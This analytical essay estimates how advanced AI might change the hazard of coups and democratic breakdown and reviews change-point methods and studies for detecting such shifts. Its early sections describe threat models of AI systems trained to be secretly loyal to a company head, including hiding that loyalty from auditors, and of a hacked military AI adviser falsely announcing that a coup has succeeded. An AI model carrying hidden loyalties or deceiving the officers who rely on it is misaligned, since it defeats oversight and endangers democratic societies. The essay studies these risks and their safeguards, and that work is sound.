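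The simplest version of the model, which has no predictors and puts the mean strength of regimes at 0.4, gives a rough idea of the size of the effect. In that version, about 35% of the regimes that face an attempt would fall however few people joined (θ below 0), and 27% would survive even if everyone joined (θ above 1). In the remaining 38%, the outcome depends on whether people coordinate, and mostly they fail to. The overall success rate is 45%. If a single person could commit all the forces now divided among many participants, every coup with θ below 1 would succeed, and the rate would rise to 73%. This is only an illustration, and it relies on the doubtful assumption that the number of attempts stays the same.

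AI systems with secret loyalties would make new kinds of plotter possible. Forethought is most worried about the head of an AI company, who could tell an obedient AI workforce to make the next generation of systems secretly loyal to them. Those systems would pass the loyalty on to later ones and eventually to military robots. It would be hard to detect, particularly if the auditors had weaker AI than the company. Coup data might not include such a takeover, because Powell and Thyne require the plotters to be soldiers or other elites inside the state, which a company executive is not. A forecaster would therefore need to track democratic breakdowns as well as coups.

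Exclusive access to advanced AI would mainly make a coup faster and easier to keep secret. Building an army now takes many people a long time, and some of them would reveal the plan. A project whose AI could design weapons and run factories might build one quickly with very few people. Someone with much better hacking tools than everyone else could also seize or disable the existing army's machines. They wouldn't need to control every machine, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other units from intervening.

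One of the scenarios seems to fit Singh's theory of coups. Most officers in an army have come to rely on the same AI adviser. A few generals hack it and have it tell everyone, at the same moment, that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded. People still do the fighting, but the plotters use AI to solve their coordination problem by "making a fact" much more effectively than a radio announcement could.

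The effect in the last row of the table could make democracy much rarer in the long run, even if the hazard of breakdown stayed the same. Suppose, for illustration, that democracies break down at 2% a year and dictatorships become democratic at 4% a year. In the long run, a country will be democratic 4/(2 + 4), or 67%, of the time. If AI helped dictators stay in power and the rate at which dictatorships become democratic fell to 0.5%, that share would fall to 20%. A forecast of how many democracies will fail in the next decade would not capture this effect.

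### Why wealth and age might protect less

Coups are now mostly a problem of poor countries. The Institute for Advanced Study's *Are Military Coups Going Out of Style?* counts 29 coups and attempts since 2010, 22 of them in countries in the bottom tier of the United Nations' development ranking. Thailand is the main exception, with around 20 coups and attempts since 1932 despite decades of fast growth. Researchers disagree about why wealth protects a country, and whether that protection would survive AI depends on the reason.

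Wealth may protect against coups because soldiers and officials in rich countries live comfortably and have little to gain from one. The global-games estimates fit this account, since income lowers the desire for a coup and has no visible effect on the strength of the regime. But the contentment of soldiers and officials would not hinder a plotter who didn't need their cooperation. Wealth may also protect because governments depend on taxes from a productive population and so have reason not to alienate it. Forethought compares AI to oil in this respect, because a government that could finance itself by taxing a few AI projects would have less reason to keep citizens prosperous or to listen to them.

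In mature democracies, soldiers are loyal to the constitution and expect their comrades to be loyal too, so a would-be plotter expects to be alone and a coup is hard to coordinate. This protection took decades to develop, and replacing soldiers with machines would remove it unless the machines' makers built it in. Svolik found that it never extended to takeovers by incumbents.

Either way, the break would be in the effect of a predictor, not only in the level of the hazard. It would appear first in rich countries if they automated their armies first. In data pooled across countries, income would then seem to have stopped protecting any country, even if it still protected those that had not adopted the technology. To avoid this mistake, a model would need a separate predictor for AI adoption by armies and governments.

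Other protections might last. Wealthy democracies tend to have independent courts, a free press and enough technical talent to inspect the systems their governments buy. Some also have several competing AI companies. If these protections account for much of the measured effect of income, β could stay about the same or become more negative.

### Why the hazard might not rise

Loyal machines would also help a government facing a coup. In the simplest version of the global-games model, making every regime one standard deviation stronger would cut the success rate of coups from 45% to about 13%. In Capozza's model, plotters would see that their chances had worsened, and most would never attempt a coup.

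AI could also help governments find plots. Suppose that plotters must recruit 30 officers and that each has a 2% chance of giving the plot away. The plot then has a 55% chance (0.98³⁰) of staying secret. If AI surveillance raises the risk to 5% per recruit, the chance falls to 21%. But if AI also reduces the number of recruits needed from 30 to three, the chance rises to 86% despite the surveillance. These numbers are invented, but they show that the size of the conspiracy can matter more than the quality of the surveillance. Ordinary officers who faced the surveillance but had no robots to take the place of recruits would find it harder to keep a plot secret than they do now.

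Much of the case for optimism comes from Forethought itself, which stated in April 2025 that all three risk factors required AI far more capable than the systems of the time, and that two of them also required institutions to deploy it. Armies are cautious about giving machines control of weapons, and military and government systems will attract a lot of scrutiny. The proposed safeguards include training AI systems to refuse to help with coups, having outsiders audit them for secret loyalties, buying military AI from several suppliers and ensuring that no single person can command enough of it to take power. If such measures are in place early enough, the risk could be very low, perhaps even lower than today's, because a well-designed machine would refuse every illegal order, which soldiers have not always done.

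A leader who wants power might remove the safeguards. Forethought replies that some would be hard for one person to remove alone, and that many people who seize power are opportunists who would never try without an easy opportunity. That seems plausible for a company executive, but it is less reassuring about an elected leader who has spent years weakening other checks, or a government that rushes robots into service because it fears losing a war.

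Both sides could be right, perhaps most likely if coups became rarer and incumbent takeovers more common. The tools that protect a ruler from his officers would also help him against the opposition, the courts and the electoral commission. If AI halved the hazard of coups against democracies and raised the hazard of takeovers by half, total breakdowns would rise by about a quarter, based on the shares of past breakdowns that Treisman found under the Freedom House ratings. The total would hardly change under Polity's ratings, where coups make up a much larger share. In either case, a forecaster who looked only at coups would wrongly conclude that democracies had become safer.

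### What earlier technologies did

Several studies measure the political effects of earlier technologies, but those closest to AI's possible effects measure protest, trust in government or the size of armies, not coups or democratic breakdowns. They can show how a technology might change political behaviour and how long that might take, but they can't provide an estimate of the hazard.

All of them also face the identification problem of separating the effect of a technology from the effects of whatever led people to adopt it. Mobile phone companies, for instance, build masts in cities first, and cities have more protests anyway. Manacorda and Tesei (2019), in *Liberation Technology*, dealt with this by using lightning, because storms damage phone equipment and coverage in Africa spread more slowly where lightning was more frequent. The difference was small, about 0.25 percentage points of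 coverage a year for one standard deviation of lightning, but it had nothing to do with politics. They divided the continent into squares about 55 kilometres across and compared squares within the same country from 1998 to 2012. They also confirmed that lightning had no relation to protest before phones arrived.

On average, phones had no effect on the number of protests. But when a country's economic growth fell by four percentage points, protests per person rose by between 8% and 23% more in areas with full phone coverage than in areas with none. Phones therefore changed how strongly economic growth affected protests, which an analyst looking only for a step change in the total number of protests would have missed. Survey data suggested that people with phones responded more strongly both to bad economic news and to other people's protesting, as one would expect if phones help people coordinate.

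Governments can use phones too, for surveillance and propaganda, and the effect of mobile internet seems to depend on who controls it. *3G Internet and Confidence in Government* (Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya, 2021) combined data on the spread of 3G networks with surveys of 840,537 people in 116 countries. 3G lowered approval of governments that did not censor the internet, most of all where they censored traditional media, but had no such effect where governments censored the internet. According to FREE Policy Briefs' *Political Implications of the Rise of Mobile Broadband Internet* (2021), a decade of 3G expansion reduced approval as much as a 2.2-percentage-point rise in unemployment would. Guriev and colleagues also found that in Europe, incumbent parties lost votes and populist opposition parties gained them. Losing an election is a normal part of democracy and does not amount to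 democratic breakdown, though the winners may later dismantle democratic institutions.

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao, Yang and Yuchtman, 2023) studied facial-recognition AI in China and found that local governments bought more of it after unrest and that these purchases reduced later unrest. Police buy cameras where they expect trouble, which would bias a simple comparison of places with and without them, so the study used variation in the weather, which affects whether crowds gather. This is good evidence that AI can help an incumbent control the public. It is less informative about coups, because officers planning one do not usually gather in public and because China's political regime did not change during the period studied.

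The railway is the best precedent for a technology that changed how many people a ruler needed. Before railways, a large army had to live off the land it marched through, so an army of millions would have starved. Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012), in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, collected data on 13 great powers from 1600 to 2000 and tested for breaks in wartime army size at three dates. They found no increase after 1789, although many scholars credit the French Revolution with inventing the mass army. After 1859, when armies first made major use of railways, armies were about two million men larger on average, and the share of the population under arms was two percentage points higher. Much of this increase reversed after 1970, with the arrival of modern cruise missiles.

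Onorato and colleagues cite evidence that governments preparing for war nationalized railways and influenced their routes but, with a few exceptions, did not build more track. This addresses the objection that preparing for war might have led countries to build more railways. When the researchers added the length of each country's railways and its possession of cruise missiles to the model, the breaks at 1859 and 1970 were no longer statistically significant, which suggests that these technologies, or something closely tied to them, account for the changes. The researchers are less confident about the missiles because they have no similar evidence on why countries acquired them.

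The fall in army size after 1970 is the closest historical precedent for rulers needing fewer soldiers, and coup attempts became rarer over the same period. This is mildly reassuring at most, because great powers have few coups in any period and a smaller army still consists of people who can refuse orders.

The railway also took a long time to have its full effect. Inventors had the idea at the start of the 19th century, but armies made little use of it until 1859. In the war years of the 19th century, the great powers mobilized an average of 1.7% of their populations, about the same as in the two centuries before. The figure doubled to 3.4% in the 20th century, mainly because of the two world wars. An observer in 1900 who knew only the mobilization figures would have had little reason to suspect a break. Onorato and colleagues took the date of 1859 from military history. If they had estimated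 it from the mobilization figures, they might well have arrived at 1914.

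## How change-point models find a break

A change-point model treats the date of a break as unknown and estimates it along with the rates before and after. Onorato and colleagues could take their break date, 1859, from military history because historians already knew when armies began to move by rail. Nobody has such a date for transformative AI yet, and a researcher who guesses one can easily guess wrong. *The New Econometrics of Structural Change* (Hansen 2001) counts tests for a break of unknown date, and methods of estimating that date, among the three major innovations of the preceding 15 years.

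### One break in a series of counts

Suppose, for illustration, that a region has 40 coups in one decade and 20 in the next, with these yearly counts:

- Years 1–10: 4, 5, 3, 4, 6, 3, 4, 3, 5, 3
- Years 11–20: 2, 3, 1, 2, 2, 1, 3, 2, 2, 2

The simplest change-point model assumes that the counts follow a Poisson distribution, with a rate of λ₁ a year up to some date and λ₂ a year after it. For any candidate date, the best estimates of the two rates are just the average counts on either side. The researcher then compares the fit with that of a single constant rate λ₀, which here is 3 a year. If S₁ coups occurred before the date and S₂ after it, the log-likelihood (the log of the probability of the data) rises by

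gain = S₁ log(λ₁/λ₀) + S₂ log(λ₂/λ₀)

The other terms in the Poisson formula cancel because both models expect 60 coups in total. For a break after year 10, the gain is 40 log(4/3) + 20 log(2/3) = 11.5 − 8.1 = 3.4. The data are therefore about 30 times (e^3.4) as probable under the best pair of rates as under the best single rate. Repeating the calculation for other dates gives these results:

| Break after year | Rate before | Rate after | Gain | Test statistic (twice the gain) |
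|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.0 | 2.8 | 0.54 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 4.4 | 2.5 | 2.00 | 4.0 |
| 7 | 4.1 | 2.4 | 2.24 | 4.5 |
| 9 | 4.1 | 2.1 | 3.35 | 6.7 |
| 10 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 3.40 | 6.8 |
| 12 | 3.8 | 1.9 | 2.99 | 6.0 |
| 15 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 1.21 | 2.4 |

Year 10 gives the largest gain, so it is the estimated change point, but year 9 does almost as well. The two dates differ only in whether year 10, which had three coups, falls before or after the break. Three coups in a year are about as likely at a rate of four a year as at a rate of two, so that year's count barely helps in choosing between the two dates.

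The remaining question is whether there was a break at all. Two rates can never fit worse than one, because the two can be equal, so some gain in fit will appear even if nothing has changed. The usual approach is to double the gain, which gives 6.8 here, and compare it with the values that chance alone would produce.

### Why searching for the date raises the bar

If the researcher chose year 10 before seeing the data, the statistic would exceed 3.84 by chance alone only 5% of the time. A value of 6.8 has a p-value of about 0.009. The Chow test, the standard test for a break at a known date in a regression, works on the same principle.

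A researcher who found year 10 by trying every date had many more chances of a false alarm. The example has about 15 candidate dates once the first and last few years are excluded. If the tests on them were independent, at least one would pass the 5% threshold 54% of the time in a series with no break. Neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the real figure is lower, but it is still far above 5%. The threshold therefore has to be high enough that the largest of the test statistics would rarely exceed it by chance.

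*Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point* (Andrews 2003) gives such thresholds, which depend on how much of the series the researcher searches.

| Dates searched | 5% threshold | Does 6.8 pass? |
|---|---|---|
| One date, fixed in advance | 3.84 | Yes |
| Middle fifth of the series | 6.40 | Yes |
| Middle half | 7.87 | No |
| Middle 70% (the usual choice) | 8.68 | No |
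| Middle 90% | 9.71 | No |

With the usual choice, 6.8 also misses the 10% threshold of 7.12. These values come from a correction to a table Andrews published ten years earlier, but the error affected only tests in which eight parameters may change. Anatolyev and Kosenok (2009), in *Another numerical method of finding critical values for the Andrews stability test*, calculated the thresholds directly instead of simulating them and got 8.86 and 7.30, so 6.8 falls slightly further short. Its p-value is about 0.12.

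All these thresholds assume a long series. For short ones, Boldea and Hall recommend the bootstrap, which simulates the threshold from the data. In the coup example, a researcher would generate 20 years of counts at a constant rate of three a year, search them for the best break, record its statistic, and repeat this perhaps a thousand times. By a rough calculation, the best statistic would exceed 6.8 in 6% or 7% of the simulated series, so the example still narrowly misses the 5% threshold. If two of the later coups had happened in the first decade, making the totals 42 and 18, the statistic would have been 9.9 and would have passed every test in the table.

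The threshold also rises with the number of parameters that may change. It is 11.72 for two parameters, such as the level of the hazard and the effect of income, and 18.32 for five. A researcher who suspects that AI has changed one particular effect is therefore more likely to detect the change by testing that effect alone. Searching a narrower range of dates also lowers the threshold. If armies in some region automated between two known years, the researcher could search only those years, but would have to choose the range before looking at the coup data.

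Testing for a break at a single guessed date is risky because the result can be significant even if the break happened in another year. In *Online Appendix for Characterizing and assessing temporal heterogeneity*, Hermansen, Knutsen and Nygård simulated democracy scores for ten imaginary countries in which the average rose from 0.35 to 0.40 in 1950. A researcher who assumed a break in any year from 1922 to 1958 would have found it statistically significant in a Chow test, so even a mistaken theory about the 1920s would have seemed strongly supported. Similarly, a researcher who tested for a break in the year a famous AI model was released might get a significant result from a change with a different cause.

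### A probability for every date

A Bayesian analysis gives each possible date a probability of being the break, instead of looking for the single best date. Western and Kleykamp (2004), in *A Bayesian Change Point Model for Historical Time Series Analysis*, introduced such a model for political data, which estimates the change point along with the other parameters. They applied it to wage growth in rich countries and found a break in 1976.

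For the coup example, suppose that, before seeing the data, a break is equally likely after any of the first 19 years, and that each rate has a gamma prior with a = 3 and b = 1 (equivalent to one extra year with three coups). The posterior probability of each break date is then proportional to the probability of the data given a break at that date, averaged over the priors for the two rates.

The probabilities form a broad hump. Year 10 has 17% of the probability and year 9 has 16%. Years 9 to 12 together have 57%, and years 5 to 14 have 85%. Even assuming a break occurred, these data leave its date uncertain by about a decade.

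The same calculation gives a likelihood ratio for a break against no break. If the researcher had specified year 10 in advance, the ratio would be 9.3. This is lower than the earlier figure of 30 because it averages over possible rates instead of using the two that fit best. If the break could have come in any year, the ratio falls to 2.8 because the average also includes many dates that fit the data badly. A Bayesian analysis therefore automatically accounts for not knowing the date.

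The researcher's conclusion should depend on how likely a break seemed beforehand. A ratio of 2.8 raises the probability of a break from 50% to 74%, but from 10% to only 24%.

A larger change is much easier to detect. *Change point models*, part of the guide to the statistics program Stan, fits the same model to British coal-mining disasters, which averaged 3.1 a year up to 1891 and 0.9 afterwards. The test statistic for that break is about 70. Coup forecasters are unlikely to have such clear data, since few regions have ever had three coups a year for 40 years.

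The statistician Andrew Gelman dislikes asking whether a change point exists. In *From the Stan users list* (2016), he recommends making the size of the change a continuous parameter that can be zero or close to it. In the coup example, with the date fixed at year 10, the estimated fall in the rate is 50%, with a 95% interval from about 15% to 71%. A prior that makes small changes more likely than large ones would shrink this estimate. With a normal prior on the log of the ratio of the two rates, with mean zero and standard deviation 0.5, the estimated fall is about 41%. Such an estimate is arguably more useful to a forecaster than a significance test, because forecasting requires a rate, and a 10% fall in the rate changes the forecast very little.

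### More than one break

Three breaks in 75 years of annual data could fall in 64,824 combinations of years, and each combination needs its own set of rates. Chib (1998), in *Estimation and comparison of multiple change-point models*, made such problems manageable by treating the process as a series of hidden states. The process starts in the first state and can never return to one it has left. Each year it either stays in its current state or moves to the next, and a year in which it moves is a change point.

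The computer then repeats three steps thousands of times. First, it draws a plausible path through the hidden states, using its current estimates of the rates. Second, it draws a new rate for each state from the gamma distribution described earlier, counting only the coups and years that the path assigns to that state. Third, it updates the yearly probability of moving to the next state. The share of repetitions in which the first move happens in, say, 1991 is the posterior probability that the first break came in that year.

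One-way movement seems reasonable for a technology that is unlikely to disappear, but less so for something like the Cold War, after which the old hazard might return. The researcher must also choose the number of breaks, and the model will always fit that number. Researchers usually fit versions with zero, one, two and more breaks and compare how probable each makes the data. Those who prefer significance tests can add one break at a time until the next is not significant. Boldea and Hall suggest a 1% threshold for each test if there may be up to five breaks, which keeps the overall chance of a false alarm to at most about 5%.

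Coup data often come as a yes or no for each country and year, or as the lifespans of democracies, and not as yearly totals. Spirling (2007), in *Bayesian Approaches for Limited Dependent Variable Change Point Problems*, showed political scientists how to apply Bayesian change-point methods to both. With yes-or-no data, the probability of a coup in a country-year changes at the unknown date. With lifespans, a break can fall in the middle of a democracy's life. Suppose that one begins in 1970 and collapses in 2010, and that the hazard changes from h₁ to h₂ in 1990. Its contribution to the likelihood is

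exp(−20h₁ − 20h₂) × h₂

because it survived 20 years at each hazard and then failed at the new one. A democracy that is still alive at the end of the data contributes the first factor only. This makes good use of scarce data, since every year of survival after the suspected break counts as evidence about the new hazard.

Some models do not require the number of breaks to be fixed in advance. Spirling's *"Turning points" in the Iraq conflict* (2007) uses an algorithm that adds and removes breaks, and finds four, all increases in violence around the time of important steps in building the new Iraqi state. Matthew Blackwell's model for counts sets no advance limit on the number of hidden states. It uses a Dirichlet process prior, under which there is always some chance that the next period belongs to a new state. It also includes a tendency to stay in the current state, which keeps the model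 from switching rapidly between two nearly identical ones. Unlike Chib's model, it allows returns to an earlier state.

Blackwell also replaced the Poisson distribution, whose variance must equal its mean, with the negative binomial, whose variance can be larger. In his simulations, Poisson models misestimated the number and dates of breaks when the variance of the counts exceeded their mean. Coup counts probably have the same problem, because coups tend to cluster. If the variance of yearly counts in the forty-and-twenty example were twice the mean, the test statistic, adjusted for the extra variance, would be only about 3.4, too low to establish a break even at a date fixed in advance.

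Models whose prior leaves the number of breaks open tend to find too many. When Blackwell applied his model to monthly deaths and injuries from terrorism between 1970 and 2015, some of the change points marked single months with very high casualties, such as September 2001. An analyst looking for structural breaks would have to discard these.

### Using a panel of countries

Panel data, with one observation per country per year, preserve the differences between countries that a worldwide total hides. Hermansen and colleagues developed a change-point method for panel data that works with most of the regressions political scientists use. It requires no prior, and its main output is a confidence curve, which shows how compatible each possible break date is with the data.

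To build the curve, the researcher fits the regression once for each candidate year, with a break in that year, and subtracts each log-likelihood from the highest one. Twice this difference is the year's deviance. The standard thresholds don't apply to it because the break date can change only in whole years. So for each candidate year, the researcher simulates many datasets with a break in that year and calculates the year's deviance in each. The curve's height at that year is the share of simulated deviances that are smaller than the deviance in the real data. The years with a height below 0.95 form a 95% confidence set.

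In the simulation with ten imaginary countries, the 95% set for the break date ran from 1948 to 1953, whereas the Chow test had passed for dates spanning 37 years. The 95% interval for the size of the change was about 0.04 to 0.07, which contains the true value of 0.05.

Estimates from coup data will rarely be this precise. The simulation had 1,010 observations of a continuous score, with noise of only 0.10, so the shift was about eight times its standard error. The test statistic was therefore roughly 63, compared with 6.8 in the forty-and-twenty example. A continuous democracy score changes a little every year in every country, while a coup variable is zero in about 97% of country-years.

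Boldea and Hall point out that, as the data grow, researchers can generally pin down the date of a break in a panel but not in a single series. Another 30 years of counts at either end of the coup example would sharpen the estimates of the two rates, but only the counts around the break can show whether it came after year 9 or year 10. More countries would help, because each one adds an observation of those same years. But the theory is most complete for linear models. Poisson, logit and probit models are nonlinear, and results for nonlinear models in general are much more limited, which is another reason to rely on simulation.

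The confidence-curve method assumes that a break occurred, so it always produces a best estimate of the break year. If nothing changed, the confidence set will usually be very wide, as it was when Hermansen and colleagues re-examined a supposed 1974 break in the effect of farm labour on democratic survival. They recommend also checking whether the confidence interval for the size of the change includes zero, and plotting a "monitoring bridge", a running measure of how far the data have departed from a model with constant parameters. If the bridge goes outside its bounds, something in the model has changed, though not necessarily the parameter of interest.

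### Gradual and staggered changes

Simulations have given different results on how well a model that assumes a sudden break handles a gradual change. When Hermansen and colleagues spread the change over eight years and then over 16, the confidence sets became somewhat wider but still centred on the right period. Amano and Nakajima, in *Estimating Waves of Temporal Heterogeneity*, got much worse results. They simulated 100 countries over 50 periods, with an effect that declined steadily from 10 to zero between periods 11 and 40. The change-point model put a single break near the middle and estimated a fall of only 5.9. It also estimated a statistically significant effect of 1.8 in the last ten periods, when the true effect was zero.

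The two results are compatible because the slower transition in the first simulation took up about a sixth of the series, while the one in the second took up more than half. A change-point model can treat a fairly quick transition as sudden, but during a long one it averages the old process with the new. If the declining effect were the protection that wealth gives democracies, a forecaster using the model would conclude that some protection remained after it had disappeared.

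Amano and Nakajima propose a model in which the effect can change slightly every period. It estimated the fall at 10.5, but it needs a lot of data. When they applied it to transitions to democracy, which occurred in 2.3% of their observations, the estimates fluctuated wildly until they imposed a prior that allowed only very small changes. Coup attempts are about as rare, so if the model produced a smooth curve for them, much of the smoothness would come from the prior.

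Countries may also change at different times. Hermansen and colleagues simulated two countries with identical shifts, one in the mid-1930s and the other 35 years later. When they pooled the data and looked for a single break, the confidence set covered almost every year from 1935 to 1975, and the best estimate was 1957, when neither country changed. Analysing each country separately and then combining the curves gave a much better estimate of the size of the shift. This approach works for democracy scores, but many countries have had one coup or none, which is too few to estimate even one coup rate well.

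Another way to deal with staggered adoption is to look for a break along a variable other than time. The method can use any variable that puts observations in order. A researcher could rank country-years by the share of the army's work done by machines, and estimate the level of automation at which the hazard changes. Countries that automated in different decades would then contribute to the same estimate. This requires a good measure of military automation, and it doesn't separate the effect of automation from the effects of whatever led countries to automate.

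### Recent breaks and changes in coding

A break near the end of a series is hard to find because few observations follow it. Suppose a rate of three coups a year doubles, and the counts match the rates exactly. The test statistic is 10.2 if the rate doubles halfway through a 20-year series, but only 4.1 if it doubles two years before the end.

Researchers normally exclude both ends of the series from the search. With the usual 15% cut from each end, a search of coup data from 1950 to 2026 would stop at about 2015, before any plausible effect of AI. Cutting only 5% would extend the search to about 2022 but raise the threshold to 9.71. A standard change-point search is therefore more useful for studying past breaks than for detecting one as it happens, which requires methods designed for that purpose.

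Changes in how researchers record events can also look like breaks. About a fifth of the Cline Center's 1,000 coup events are conspiracies. Suppose the events had been spread evenly over time and the coders had stopped recording conspiracies halfway through. The yearly count would have dropped by a fifth, and the test statistic would have been about 11, which is significant even when the test searches the middle 90% of the series for a break. A longer series with more events would make this false break look more significant.

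Researchers can check a break by running the same test on two independently coded datasets. A real break should appear in both at about the same date, while a change in one team's coding rules should appear only in that team's data. This check won't help if both teams rely on the same newspapers and those newspapers change what they cover. AI could create a similar false break in both datasets by making it easier to search the world's press, so that coders find obscure plots they would once have missed. The recorded rate of coups would then rise even if the real rate had stayed the same.

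## Breaks found in the record of coups and democratic breakdown

*Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution* (Djuve, Knutsen and Wig 2018) is the longest search for breaks in political hazards. It dates the beginning and end of more than 1,900 political regimes in 197 countries and colonies between 1789 and 2016. It defines a regime as the formal and informal rules that determine who becomes and stays leader. A breakdown is any substantial change in those rules, so the count includes revolutions, conquests and democratic reforms as well as coups and incumbent takeovers.

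Among change-point models with two to five breaks in the yearly frequency of regime breakdowns, the model with four fitted best, placing them in 1798, 1881, 1913 and 1995. Breakdowns were common from 1798 to 1881 and from 1913 to 1995, and much rarer in between and since. Between 1880 and the First World War, 1% to 5% of regimes broke down each year. In 1848, the year of revolutions in Europe, about 20% did, and the years just after each world war came close to that.

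When Djuve and colleagues ran the model on coups alone, they found different breaks, at about 1960 and 1981, with a period of frequent coups between them. A forecaster who used the breaks for all breakdowns to forecast coups would have put the end of that period 14 years too late. For popular uprisings, the breaks were around 1848 and 1917.

The break in 1960 may reflect decolonization rather than a structural break. The data include colonies, and most African colonies became independent at about that time. Suppose half the world's territories are colonies with no coups and the other half are independent countries with a hazard of 4% a year. The average hazard is 2%. If the colonies become independent and face the same 4%, the average doubles, although the hazard in independent countries has not changed. The change-point model had no predictors, so it could not separate this effect from a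 real change in α.

Djuve and colleagues also estimated the effects of several predictors separately for each period. A doubling of income lowered the odds of a regime-ending coup by about 1% before 1962, 25% in 1962–81 and 24% after 1981. They report that poorer countries had systematically more coups only in 1962–81, because the effect was statistically significant only in that period. But the nearly identical estimate for the years after 1981 suggests that the pattern continued. That estimate is less precise, probably because there were fewer coups, and this alone makes it insignificant.

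The evidence for a changed effect is stronger for economic growth. The estimate for 1981–2014 is six times the one for 1962–81, and by a rough calculation the gap is about 2.4 standard errors. That would be fairly good evidence if growth were the only predictor examined, but one gap of that size is not very surprising when several predictors are compared across three periods.

### The end of the Cold War

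The end of the Cold War is the break that political scientists have studied most. *Electoral Reversals* (Goemans and Marinov, 2011) examined more than 200 coups between 1960 and 2001 and found that most successful plotters before 1990 kept power for themselves. After 1990, coups became rarer, and 74% of them led to competitive elections within five years.

Goemans and Marinov explain both changes with a small model of a plotter's decision. He can accept the status quo, which is worth q to him, or attempt a coup, which succeeds with probability s. After a success he can hold elections, worth e, or try to stay in power. Staying is worth 1 if it works, which it does with probability r, and nothing if it fails. He will therefore stay in power if r is at least e, and he will attempt the coup in the first place if

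s × (the larger of r and e) ≥ q

Foreign donors usually cannot react fast enough to stop a coup, so they have little effect on s. But they have years to put pressure on a new junta, which lowers r.

Suppose s is 0.5 and e is 0.4. During the Cold War r is 0.8, so a coup is worth 0.4. One plotter lives under a mediocre government (q = 0.3) and another under a terrible one (q = 0.1). Both attempt coups, and both stay in power if they succeed. Then the Cold War ends, donors begin to insist on elections, and r falls to 0.3. A coup is now worth 0.2. The first plotter no longer attempts one, but the second still does and holds elections afterwards. The fall in r alone has made coups rarer and elections after them more likely.

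The evidence on foreign aid supports this account. After the Cold War, countries that depended heavily on Western aid were more likely to hold elections after a coup. Between 1960 and 1990, aid made no difference to how soon elections came. Aid probably had a causal effect, since Western governments changed their policy largely because the Soviet Union collapsed, which had little to do with whether a particular junta wanted elections.

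Goemans and Marinov assumed a break in 1990, based on the history of the Cold War, and compared coups before and after that year, as they had in an earlier draft, *Putsch for Democracy* (2008). The comparison shows that the two periods differ, but not exactly when the change happened.

A list of coups against democracies gives some independent support. *Supplemental Material for Nancy Bermeo, “On Democratic Backsliding”* (Bermeo 2016) classifies such coups as "promissory" if the plotters promised to restore democracy. It counts 11 of the 13 coups between 1991 and 2014 as promissory, the exceptions being Fiji in 2000 and Thailand in 2014. Such promises are easy to make, but the fact that plotters felt obliged to make them fits the idea that outsiders had begun to demand elections.

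The end of the Cold War explains the fall in the number of coups less well. Djuve and colleagues estimated the date of the fall instead of assuming it, and got 1981, most of a decade before the Cold War ended. Western pressure for elections may have kept coups rare after 1990, but it can hardly have started the decline.

Goemans and Marinov also suggest that outside pressure helped democracy survive in poor countries, where one would expect it to fail. The average income of the world's democracies fell from $11,510 before 1990 to $8,883 afterwards, in 1995 dollars, because many poor countries had become democracies. Treisman's estimate of the effect of income implies that this fall would raise the typical hazard of democratic breakdown by only about 17%, so a small effect from outside pressure would have been enough to offset it.

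### When income began to matter more

Hermansen and colleagues applied their confidence-curve method to the relation between income and democracy. They used V-Dem's electoral democracy score, which runs from 0 to 1, for 1789 to 2015, and searched for a break between 1828 and 2002. The only plausible year was 1989, when the effect of income on the next year's score became stronger. The increase was statistically significant but tiny, about 0.001 for each 2.7-fold difference in income.

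The worldwide figure is small partly because it averages regions with different histories.

| Region | Estimated break | Increase in the effect of income |
|---|---|---|
| Whole world | 1989 | 0.001 |
| Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union | 1989 | 0.011 |
| Western Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand | 1944 | 0.002 |
| Middle East and North Africa | None clear (best guess 1974) | About zero |

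Hermansen and colleagues offer a plausible explanation for Eastern Europe. Soviet power had kept both rich and poor countries autocratic, so income could make little difference to their politics. Once Soviet power ended, any of them could democratize, and the richer ones were more likely to. The end of Nazi occupation may have had a similar effect in Western Europe. However, democracy may also affect income, so the break could be in the correlation between the two rather than in income's effect on democracy.

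The 1989 break could be the largest of several. The method tests for one break at a time, and when Hermansen and colleagues tried it on simulated data with two, it often missed the smaller break if that change was 70% of the size of the larger.

Their other application shows how much harder this becomes when the data record only whether democracies broke down. The political scientist Michael Albertus argued in 2017 that landowners who depend on cheap farm labour threaten democracy, but that financial globalization, land reform and rural civil wars had weakened this threat by the 1970s. He split the postwar data at 1974 and found a robust effect only in the earlier period. He knew that 1974 was somewhat arbitrary, since some of these changes had begun before then.

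Hermansen and colleagues searched for a break in any year from 1968 to 1980. The best estimate was 1972, but the 95% confidence set included every year in that range. The effect seemed to weaken by 1.1 on the model's scale, but the 95% interval ran from a weakening of 3.5 to a strengthening of 1.5. These results are consistent with no change, but Hermansen and colleagues don't conclude that nothing changed. The data had many gaps and democracies rarely break down, so they could have missed even a substantial change.

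A forecaster testing whether AI had weakened the protection that wealth gives democracies would be in much the same position, because they would again be looking for a change in one predictor's effect on democratic survival, and breakdowns are just as rare.

### Civil war

Luo and Choi (2021), in *Economic development, population and civil war*, found no significant change in the effects of income, population and previous war on civil war from 1945 to 1999. Many scholars and journalists had believed that the end of the Cold War also changed the causes of civil war. The paper's model uses data on 156 countries and estimates a separate effect of each factor for each of the 55 years. None of the yearly effects differed significantly from its average over the whole period. Effects in the years picked out as possible breaks did not differ significantly from those in the years before them, and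 a model with constant effects did just as well.

This is weaker evidence of stability than it seems, because their tests are better at finding one unusual year than a lasting change. Suppose that each yearly estimate has a standard error of 1, and that the true effect rises by 1 halfway through the period and stays there. Each year's effect is then only half a standard error from the overall average, so no year will stand out. But the average of the last 28 years will differ from the average of the first 27 by almost four standard errors. Luo and Choi did not make that comparison. Their results do suggest that the general level of risk was unusual in 1991 and 1992, although the difference from other years was not statistically significant.

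Wars can change in size as well as frequency. Cunen, Hjort and Nygård applied an earlier form of the confidence-curve method to a series of battle deaths to look for a change in the size distribution of the largest wars. Coup forecasters similarly have to choose between counting attempts and measuring their consequences.

The studies that bear on the end of the Cold War give different answers for different processes.

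| Process | Change at about that time? | Source of the date | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elections after coups | Yes, much more common | Assumed (1990) | Goemans and Marinov |
| Frequency of regime-ending coups | No, the decline began in about 1981 | Estimated | Djuve and colleagues |
| Frequency of all regime breakdowns | Yes, rarer from 1995 | Estimated | Djuve and colleagues |
| Effect of income on democracy scores | Yes, slightly stronger from 1989 | Estimated | Hermansen and colleagues |
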